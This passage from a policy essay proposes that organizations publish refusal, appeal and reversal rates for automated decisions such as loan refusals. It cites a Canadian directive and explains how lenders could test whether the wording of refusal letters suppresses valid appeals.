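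Better notices would still only help people who read them, so outsiders also need a way to see how refusals turn out. Organizations could publish how many people they refuse, how many appeal and how many decisions they reverse. All three numbers matter because a reversal rate alone can mislead. Random audits of unappealed refusals could then estimate how many of those were wrong.

Canada offers a partial precedent. Shen, Tao and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Regulatable AI Systems*, quote a government directive that requires federal bodies to publish information on how effective and efficient their automated decision systems are, monitor outcomes, and check that the data are accurate and up to date. The quoted requirements don't mention reversal rates, but a department could reasonably report them as a measure of effectiveness. Shen and colleagues also warn that people can game monitoring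 metrics. A lender could lower its reversal rate by rejecting more appeals, or reduce the number of appeals by lengthening its form.

Published reversal rates might also influence applicants directly. A vague refusal might leave the woman with the payslip too pessimistic to appeal, but she might try if the letter stated that the lender changed its decision in 25% of reviews last year. People with hopeless cases might try too, since an average doesn't show how strong any one case is. This effect is also untested, and telling her the date would be much more useful than giving her a reversal rate.

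Companies that already test their letters could check whether the wording suppresses valid appeals with little extra work. The lender that keeps whichever refusal brings the fewest complaints could randomly assign two versions and compare how many *successful* appeals each produces. It wouldn't need to audit every file, provided its reviewers are accurate and don't know which letter each applicant received. Satisfaction scores can't replace this count because people may be just as satisfied with an empty explanation, as in the Social Security experiment.

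If a tenth of refusals are wrong, detecting a fall from 10% to 9% in the share of wrongly refused applicants who appeal would take about 270,000 refusals, more than many lenders issue in a year. A regulator could ask several lenders to run the same test and pool the results. Smaller companies could at least give volunteers sample refusals with planted mistakes and count how many volunteers find the mistakes and start an appeal. This would show whether a letter makes errors hard to spot, but not whether it makes real applicants reluctant to complain.
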